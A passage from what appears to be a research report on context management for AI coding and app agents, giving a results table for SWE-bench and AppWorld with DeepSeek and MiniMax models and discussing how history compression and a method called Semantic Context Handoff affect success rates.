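| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 68.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 86.9% |
| SWE-bench, MiniMax | 64.7% | 75.3% | 66.7% | 74.0% |
| AppWorld, DeepSeek | 86.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% | 88.5% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax | 84.4% | 71.0% | 62.6% | 86.3% |

On the coding tasks, every method in the table that shortened the history beat keeping all of it. An agent that kept only its recent history solved 84.0% in one run with DeepSeek, so most of the gain over full history came from removing text. Recovering old evidence added a few more points. But in AppWorld, compression lowered MiniMax's score by 13 to 22 points, while Semantic Context Handoff removed the old text without any such loss. The kind of task can't fully explain MiniMax's loss, because compression lowered DeepSeek's score there by at most three points, though on a different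 sample of tasks.
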